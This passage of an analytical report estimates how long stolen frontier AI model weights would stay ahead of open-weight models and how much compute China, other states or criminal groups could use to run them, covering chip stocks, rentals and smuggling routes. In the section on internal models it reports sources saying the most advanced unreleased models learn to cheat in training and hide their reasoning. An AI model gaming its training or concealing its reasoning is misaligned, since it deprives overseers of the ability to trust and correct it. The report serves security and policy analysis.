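This difference probably arises because developers can train their models on public questions, or on tasks very like them. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and says its own estimate may therefore be too low. But eight to ten months may be too high. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, so that the questions don't reach the models' developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on some private tests. For example, OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

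Estimates for cyberattacks are mostly longer than Epoch AI's four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of the ECI made up of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of judging photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

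AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks that each need a specific skill, and it performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested it on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly worse than the strongest American closed models.

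### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag of a single model can vary severalfold from one test to another. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On that index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind at its release, the shortest lag on record at the time. On AISI's short tasks the same model was five months behind, and on the 32-step attack it did worse than a closed model seven months older.

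*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of benchmarks for each period of AI development. The set for the current period tests agents that write software, search the web and handle office tasks. GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 on these tests after six months. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out weeks earlier.

| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind | Source |
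|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated 32-step attack | More than 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Agent benchmarks | 6 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Nearly 7 | AISI |
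| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives the shortest lags. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index's weight. These are public, commercially important and easy to practise for, so developers trying to catch up will concentrate on them. Kimi K3 did much worse in mathematics and still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

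Even agent benchmarks may overstate how good open-weight models are. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, despite K3's higher score. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic provides around its model, which a thief might not get, and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

The longer estimates are probably more relevant to a thief who wants to deploy agents widely, because agents' work is long and varied, like AISI's simulated attacks. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of only about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research organisation. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long a human would need to do them.

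The analysts also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. According to Cloutier and colleagues, open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new period. An updated DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. AISI put the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in mid-2026. But Epoch AI's average rose slightly, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag has grown since DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025.

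The halving is the weakest of these claims. It rests on only three periods, and the result for each depends on which closed model the analysts start with. If they had started the latest period with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the figure would have been six months.

### How long recent models stayed ahead

The newest estimate is much shorter than most of these. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses another index from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which keeps its scale fixed so that old and new models can be compared. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175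 days behind on 1 December.

These lags are measured on the day of release, when they are shortest. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The method also counts back to a closed model that may have scored higher than the open-weight one, so K3.1 Pro could be slightly worse than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the model from which its lag is measured.

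Raschka's dates also show how long one closed model stayed ahead of open-weight models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model released before 1 September, so Fable 5 had lost its lead on this index by 4 November at the latest, 148 days (nearly five months) after its release, although Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were only two to three months behind when they came out. K3 came out in July but didn't match Fable 5, so a thief with a copy of Fable 5 would have stayed ahead until a better open-weight model appeared.

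In July scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% interval from 7 November to 22 February. For Chinese models as a group, scaling01's trend line gave 11 months. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 points on the ECI and Fable 5 at 160, so K3.1 Pro's result in November suggests that Moonshot matched Mythos Preview a little earlier than forecast. The comparison is loose because the Progress Index and the ECI measure different things.

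Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, may stay ahead for longer than its predecessors. It scores 368 on the Progress Index, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro is only 14 points above Ergo, a difference that corresponds to about three months of lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an ECI score of 174 for Fable 5.2, 14 points above Fable 5's score in June and above the earlier trend.

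### How soon developers replace their own models

A thief competing with the developer has less time. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Opus 4.6 followed after 73 days, Opus 4.7 after another 70, Opus 4.8 after 42 and Fable 5 after 12. Fable 5.1 came 84 days later, and Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November 2026, at most 71 days after that. The average interval is just under 60 days.

OpenAI released six successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and July 2026, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. The intervals between releases ranged from 28 to 98 days and averaged 56. Google was slower, releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic average 51 days between releases in the current period, down from 120 in the previous period and 213 in the one before that.

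But a new version number doesn't always mean a better model. GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 on the ECI, less than GPT-5's 150.0. GPT-5.4 was only 0.2 points better than GPT-5.3 Codex, released a month earlier, but Opus 4.6 was more than five points better than Opus 4.5. A thief selling access to GPT-5 would have had a competitive product for about four months, until GPT-5.2 came out in December, even though OpenAI had formally replaced GPT-5 after three.

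### From lag to useful lead

The lag starts at the model's release and the useful lead at the theft, so the conversion is simple:

useful lead = months from release until an open-weight model catches up + months from theft to release

If the thief steals the model after its release, the last term is negative. A thief who copied Fable 5 two months after its release would have had about three months of lead left instead of five. The thief would probably take the newest model available. If a developer releases a new model every two months and the theft happens at a random moment, the newest one will be a month old on average, so the thief loses a month of the lead.

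Stealing a model before its release can add much more to the thief's lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the public got Fable 5, a similar model. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos from 24 February. If K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos, a thief who copied Mythos that day would have been ahead for 253 days, or more than eight months.

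The table applies the formula to three lags. Three months is close to Kimi K3's lag on the Progress Index, six is Epoch AI's stricter estimate, and nine is the middle of the range for private benchmarks. The theft dates before release roughly match the delays for Mythos and GPT-4.

| Date of theft | Useful lead if the lag is 3 months | If it is 6 months | If it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months after release | 1 | 4 | 7 |
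| Day of release | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 months before release | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 7 months before release | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Four to seven months seems the most reasonable estimate of a released model's lead. Three months is probably too short for agents, because that estimate measures open-weight models on the day of their release, using an index on which they do unusually well. Nine months may be right for the hardest work, but the private tests behind that estimate could overstate the lag.

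All these figures are based on the assumption that the thief simply wants the better model. A thief who is short of chips also has to consider how much work each model can do per chip. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These prices include the seller's profit, so they don't directly measure chip use. Still, if a stolen model needs several times as many chips as a slightly weaker open-weight model for the same task, the thief may do better to use the open-weight model for routine work. The stolen model's useful lead for that work would then end sooner.

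### Models that stay inside the company

As Raschka and Epoch AI both point out, measured lags leave out models that developers haven't released. That omission could matter a great deal now. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news outlet Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Her account draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

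The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into months. But some of the results are public. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of others. At recent release rates, stealing an internal model adds about two months to the useful lead if that model is one release ahead of the public one, and about four months if it is two releases ahead.

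If the developer never releases the stolen model, there is no release date to count from, and the thief's lead lasts until someone else independently builds a model just as good. That would probably take longer than usual, since rivals would never see the model's outputs.

If developers hold more models back, open-weight models will catch up with the public frontier sooner and the lag will appear to shrink, even while the best model a thief could steal gets further ahead. scaling01 suspects that holding models back already explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success, because in July Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished training stronger models that they hadn't yet released. OpenAI told Axios that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, so the gap between released and unreleased models may grow.

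An unreleased model would also bring problems. If the thief copies it too early, it may lack the later stages of training that make it useful. Mills' sources also describe the most advanced models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, partly because they learn to cheat in training and hide their reasoning. A thief who deployed such a model across a government would face the same problem, probably with less understanding of how the model was made. This might delay wide deployment even if the thief had plenty of chips.

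### Could the lag get longer?

Moonshot, which has made the leading open-weight model several times, usually takes six months between major releases. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which new US restrictions threaten.

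Suppose that a new leading open-weight model comes out every *I* months and matches the closed frontier of *L* months earlier. A closed model then keeps its lead for between *L* and *L* + *I* months, depending on how soon an open-weight model comes out once the closed model is *L* months old. The average lead is *L* + *I*/2 months.

With a lag of three months at release and a new model every six months, closed models would keep their lead for three to nine months, or six on average. If the interval doubled to 12 months, the range would be three to 15 months and the average nine. This assumes that Moonshot is still only three months behind at each release, which is optimistic given that it has just lost much of its computing power.

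But the calculation includes only Moonshot's major open-weight releases. K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after the weights of K3. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also publish open-weight models, though many of the same restrictions apply to them. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

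Some trends point towards a shorter lag. Mozilla finds that the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. In scaling01's projections, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI. Neither Mozilla nor scaling01 had data on Fable 5.2, whose large gain makes a complete catch-up look less likely.

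American open-weight models also limit how far the lag can grow. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in December, and Amazon doesn't depend on Chinese access to chips. If every Chinese developer fell further behind than that, a thief could download Ergo or its successors, as long as American companies kept publishing them. So even if restrictions badly hurt Chinese developers, a released model's useful lead would be unlikely to rise much above six to nine months on general benchmarks. An unreleased model could stay ahead for longer, because Ergo's lag is also measured only against publicly available models.

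## How much computing power would a thief already have?

The argument's second premise is that the thief has too few chips at the time of the theft. This is plainly true of a criminal group. For a Chinese state agency, it depends on how much of China's computing power, about 2 million H100e or more, the agency could use.

### China's stock

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total in two ways, each in its own article. In the first, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips China has obtained from every known source and arrives at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

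| Where the chips came from | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Zakaria is most confident about the legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The smuggling and rental figures are much less certain. Zakaria raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single smuggling case.

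Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, not counting chips rented abroad.

The Chinese government publishes its own total for the country's AI computing power in PFLOPS, a unit of a million billion operations a second. According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the total was 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives 1.88 million for the end of March 2026 and specifies 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs just under one PFLOPS at 16 bits, so one PFLOPS is roughly one H100e.

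Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the industry ministry's figure for the end of June, or about 2.2 million H100e. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development, who gave a figure of 2.4 million PFLOPS (about 2.4 million H100e) for the same date, 50.9% more than at the end of 2025. If capacity kept growing at the pace of those six months, it would reach 3.0 to 3.6 million H100e by the end of 2026.

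The three methods give about 1.6, 1.8 and 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. These figures are fairly close for such uncertain estimates, although the official reports don't state whether their totals include smuggled chips. Outsiders can't easily check the figures by counting data centres. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because so little information is public.

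China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. These figures cover only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leave out smuggled ones. Smuggled chips add about 3 percentage points to China's share and chips from its smaller chipmakers add about 1, for a total of around 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72% in the United States.

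Zakaria estimates that China has about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100e, including chips rented abroad. The rented part is especially uncertain. King (2026) estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. The upper figure is roughly everything that was available to rent commercially.

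A thief might not want to depend on those chips. Their owners can end the contract, and whoever controls the servers might find the stolen weights. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that access is also getting harder. The estimates below therefore use only the stock inside China, taken as 2.3 million H100e, midway between the two official figures for June 2026.

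### What the H100e figure hides

The H100e doesn't account for memory, so it undervalues some chips that are good at inference. The clearest example is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. It has only about 15% of an H100's computing speed, but its memory is very fast, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving models. By Zakaria's count, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e to the total.

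If each H20 counted as a full H100, Zakaria's figure for the stock inside China would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million. That would overstate the stock, because computing speed still limits prefill. But an operator could do prefill on faster chips and decode on H20s, since the two stages can run on separate servers. An H20 is therefore considerably more useful to a thief than its H100e rating indicates.

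Other parts of the stock are probably worth less. Zakaria's count doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. China has about 320,000 A100s and A800s, which use an Nvidia design from 2020, but they add up to only about 100,000 H100e, so it would make little difference if many were no longer in use.

The Chinese-made chips matter more. They total 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei accounts for about 700,000 and nine smaller makers for the rest. Each make of chip needs its own code, so a thief would probably port the stolen model to Huawei's chips first and might never port it to most of the others. Alibaba's chips may be an exception, since its chip division has sold an estimated 470,000 of them, though these amount to only about 70,000 H100e.

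Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware when SemiAnalysis wrote *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The chips have since become more practical for inference. An engineer at the AI company ModelBest says in Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips* (June 2026) that the chips have reached a usable level, and that inference demands much less of a chip than training does.

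*AI chips* describes the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as computing speed. The newest systems have improved most on these measures, and relatively few of them are in China. China's share of the world's capacity to run agents is therefore probably below its 10% share of computing power, though the H20s narrow the difference.

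Some of the chips are also not running yet. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker delivers it, even if the delivery is to a company that assembles servers. Installing the chips can then take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

### Who owns the chips

Most of the stock seems to belong to companies. In Epoch AI's data, "China" means customers based in the country, which doesn't imply government ownership. Epoch AI hasn't yet divided the total among individual Chinese owners, so it is hard to know how much each one has.

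In ChinaTalk's second article, Nick Corvino's estimate of China's demand for computing power listed five major developers: ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. He also assumed ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-linked organisations. According to Cunningham, Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If these were about as powerful as Huawei's 910C, they would amount to about 38,000 H100e. A chat service for 100 million people, running a model like Kimi K3, would need about 26,000 H100e, so even a company outside the top five might have enough chips to run such a service.

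Smaller labs have much less computing power to spare. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 within days of launching it in July 2026, according to Shen (2026), *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

The Chinese state can at least see where much of the computing power is. CGTN reports that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS by the end of March, or 73% of the official total. More than 80% of the total was in eight regional hubs. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide.

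Running a secret model on a company's servers is much harder than monitoring them. A state agency would need the owners' cooperation or an order they couldn't refuse, and every extra company involved would make the theft harder to hide. Renting chips inside China would attract less attention, but the market is small. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Tencent manager Xie Rendong puts rentals at 5% of the total supply, though he expects 30% within three years. Five per cent of 2.3 million H100e is 115,000. Renting all of that would give the agency enough for a large chat service but not for 10 million agents.

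### How busy the chips are

The official figure for utilisation is 71.4%, but it covers all of China's computing facilities, not just those for AI. It may also be a poor measure of how much work the chips are doing. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, told the conference covered by Yicai Global that operators should distinguish between chips in a rack, chips reserved by a customer and chips steadily completing useful work.

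Corvino's estimate is much lower. Corvino starts from the workloads that Chinese companies and their users generate, and calculates that inference would keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Serving chips are idle some of the time, so Corvino divides by 55% to get 431,000. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000 H100e, the minimum needed for this work. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which gives a stock of 2.8 million H100e.

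This matches Zakaria's total almost exactly, and the two didn't compare numbers until they had finished. But the match is weak confirmation, because the last step multiplies the result by five, based on conversations and other people's estimates. Multiplying by five assumes a figure of 20%, but Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a stock of 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

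The number of tokens China processes gives another way to check how much computing power it has. Fortune (2026) reports an official figure of 140 trillion a day, published in March. A ChinaTalk reader objected that, at Corvino's conversion rate, this would take 7.3 million H100e, far more than China has. The mismatch seems to come mainly from the conversion rate, which is only about 220 tokens a second per H100e. DeepSeek's service handled about 4,950 tokens a second per chip in early 2025, and SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K3 imply about 2,400.

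At those two rates, generating 140 trillion tokens a day would take 330,000 to 680,000 H100e running constantly. If the chips were busy half the time, it would take 650,000 to 1.35 million, or a third to three-quarters of the official stock in March. This check is rough, since many of the tokens presumably come from small models that need less computing power, and companies may generate some of them on chips abroad. But it suggests that serving uses a larger share of the stock than Corvino's 20% would imply.

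The 10 million agents in the earlier estimates would use 50 trillion tokens a day, just over a third of what China was already processing each day in March.

The existing computing power has probably become more heavily used since then. Corvino says that token use has been growing about fivefold a year worldwide, while the official figure for China's computing power grew by about half in six months. Xie says that demand is growing three times faster than supply. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages were holding Chinese developers back in May 2026, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

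Yet many chips stand idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced chips alongside unused low-end and mid-range ones. Liang blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Zheng adds that some idle capacity is in regions with cheap power but few customers, and that even busy data centres have spare capacity at night.

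A thief could use some of this computing power. Agents can work overnight, and a distant data centre is less of a problem for them than for a person in a chat. But idle low-end chips would be a poor choice for a model with trillions of parameters, because each copy would need many more of them and the links between them might be too slow. Chinese companies are already short of the chips best suited to the stolen model.

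### Moving part of the stock to a stolen model

The number of chips available to the thief is:

available chips = total stock × share that can run the model well × share diverted to it

The second and third terms are uncertain. The table shows how much of the usable stock the thief would have to divert for different loads, first if all 2.3 million H100e could run the model well and then if only half could. The loads come from the earlier estimates of fleet size.

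| Load | H100e needed | Share diverted if all chips are usable | If half are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat for 100 million users, model like Kimi K3 | 26,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 million agents, 5 million tokens each, model like DeepSeek V4 Pro | 260,000 | 11% | 23% |
| Same agents, model like Kimi K3 | 480,000 | 21% | 42% |
| 10 million agents, one average coding session each, model like Kimi K3 | 1.2 million | 52% | More than the whole stock |

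The Chinese state already has enough chips to offer a stolen model widely for chat, and the country's largest companies probably do too. This would mean diverting only one or two per cent of the country's usable chips. To run a large workforce of agents, the state would have to take between a tenth and all of those chips away from other work.

How disruptive this would be depends on what the chips were doing before. If a company replaced its own model with the stolen one, its customers could keep using the service, which might even improve. If the two models were similar in size, the company could also keep much of its serving software. But the same chips would serve fewer customers if the stolen model needed more computation per token, and the developer might recognise its model if the company offered it to the public.

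Secret use in ministries or laboratories would avoid that risk, but it would take the chips away from their previous users. In a country where developers are already turning customers away, the loss of a fifth of the stock would be easy to notice. The state might accept that for a model it considered vital. It could also start with a smaller workforce. A million agents, each using 5 million tokens a day, would need about 48,000 H100e with a model like Kimi K3, or 2% of the stock.

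### Other states and criminal groups

Every other country starts with far less. If the United States has received 72% of the computing power added since 2022 and China 10%, the rest of the world has received about 18%, or roughly 3.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. Some of that presumably belongs to American cloud companies with data centres abroad, so a government couldn't count every chip on its territory as its own.

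Much of the rest is probably in rich countries on good terms with the United States. In 2025 Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue from what it calls sovereign AI, meaning government-backed projects to build up a country's own AI capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources of this demand.

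The same remainder also includes Russia's chips, and American export controls bar Russia from legally buying Nvidia's advanced chips. If Russia had 1% of the remainder, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate, it would have 36,000 H100e. With that many good chips, it could run a national chat service or about 750,000 AI agents on a model like Kimi K3, but only by using every chip. A state with a tenth as many could still equip an intelligence agency with tens of thousands of AI agents.

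For a criminal group, the number of chips it owns matters less than how many it can afford to rent. Epoch AI assumes a price of $3 an hour for a B200 when it estimates the 2025 revenue of CoreWeave, a large American cloud company. At that price, renting 16 B200s, the minimum for one copy of Kimi K3, would cost about $35,000 a month, which a successful extortion gang could pay.

Wide deployment would be far more expensive. Running a chat service on 26,000 H100s would cost about $455 million a year, and running 10 million agents on 190,000 B300s would cost about $5 billion a year. The group would also have to find cloud companies willing to rent it that many chips without asking what they were for.

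## How fast can a thief buy, smuggle or rent more chips?

A thief in China who couldn't get enough of the chips already in the country could smuggle more in, buy them legally from Nvidia, or rent them abroad. These routes supply the whole country, and most of the computing power they add each month goes to companies with their own plans for it, so a thief would get only a share. A state agency could probably claim a larger share than a private company could.

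### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines two separate calculations, one of how many chips left the legitimate supply chain outside China ("diversion") and one of how many were then sold in China ("resale"). Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two calculations should give about the same total.

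To estimate how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch AI collected the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then adjusted the total down, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, and up, because investigators miss a lot of smuggling. It assumes that they detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

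Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates diversion at about half that, 530,000 H100e (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million), because it discounts the allegations heavily before scaling them up.

For resale, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, so sellers can look for customers fairly openly and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The middle values, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds some chips for buyers who arrange their own imports. Over both years, this method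 gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate of 660,000 gives more weight to diversion because the diversion cases come with specific quantities. Its 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI estimates 480,000 H100e, or about 40,000 a month (range 16,000 to 107,000). That is three times its monthly average for 2024.

Other estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. That is about 103,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion, or 9,000 a month. Zakaria's ChinaTalk estimate for 2025 was 312,000 H100e, or 26,000 a month.

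The differences come more from the type of chip than from the number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, while Zakaria assumes a larger share of H100s. Epoch AI has some evidence for its assumption. The Financial Times reported in mid-2025 that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available chip on the black market, and Supermicro employees had allegedly begun diverting B200s that April.

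But the three estimates aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales partly from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of a typical seller, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Customs records are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, at the same price per unit of computing power as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e, or 7,500 a month.

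That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for the same two years, which seems plausible for one of several routes. It doesn't confirm the total, because countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Some of the gap between the records also probably overlaps with cases already in Epoch AI's database.

### How much one route can carry

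Half of the computing power in that database comes from a single case. US prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted to China.

According to the indictment, the route brought $510 million of servers into China between April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, that is about 29,000 H100e in no more than two months, or at least 14,000 a month. This one group may have supplied about a third of the national flow at the time.

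Enforcement can close such a route all at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. A thief who depended on smuggling could therefore lose much of the monthly supply without warning, but would keep the chips already in China.

The second-largest case is less certain. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's complicated ownership may include ties to China. It adds that its findings almost certainly understate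 chip diversion because they cover only six months of government records.

Border seizures have been small by comparison. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. If the whole gap in the customs records was smuggling, the two seizures together amount to less than an average week of smuggling through Malaysia.

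Lohn told the congressional commission in April that BIS was underfunded, and that stopping even a small fraction of the illegal shipments would justify a larger budget.

### Has the flow slowed since 2025?

No published estimate covers 2026, and the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI thought smuggling might fall because several large operations had been disrupted. The US also tightened its rules in November. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American-owned company. Nvidia has reportedly stopped server shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia.

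Prices suggest that smugglers were already failing to keep up with demand before these rules. By late October, sellers in mainland China were quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip H200 server, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). A public purchasing record from the same month lists H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or a little over $60,000. Downing reported that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million by early November.

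The rules also led sellers to offer thousands of B300s that had been destined for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. A thousand B300s equal about 2,500 H100e. Some of these chips may go to American buyers, since Asian data centres are already offering spare capacity to the American market. But a sudden surplus in the region could also help smugglers for a few months. B300 servers were still on sale in Shenzhen in late November.

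With these pressures in both directions, 40,000 H100e a month is still a reasonable guess for late 2026, but half or twice that rate wouldn't be surprising. Newer chips also raise the figure, because each one smuggled provides more computing power than an H100.

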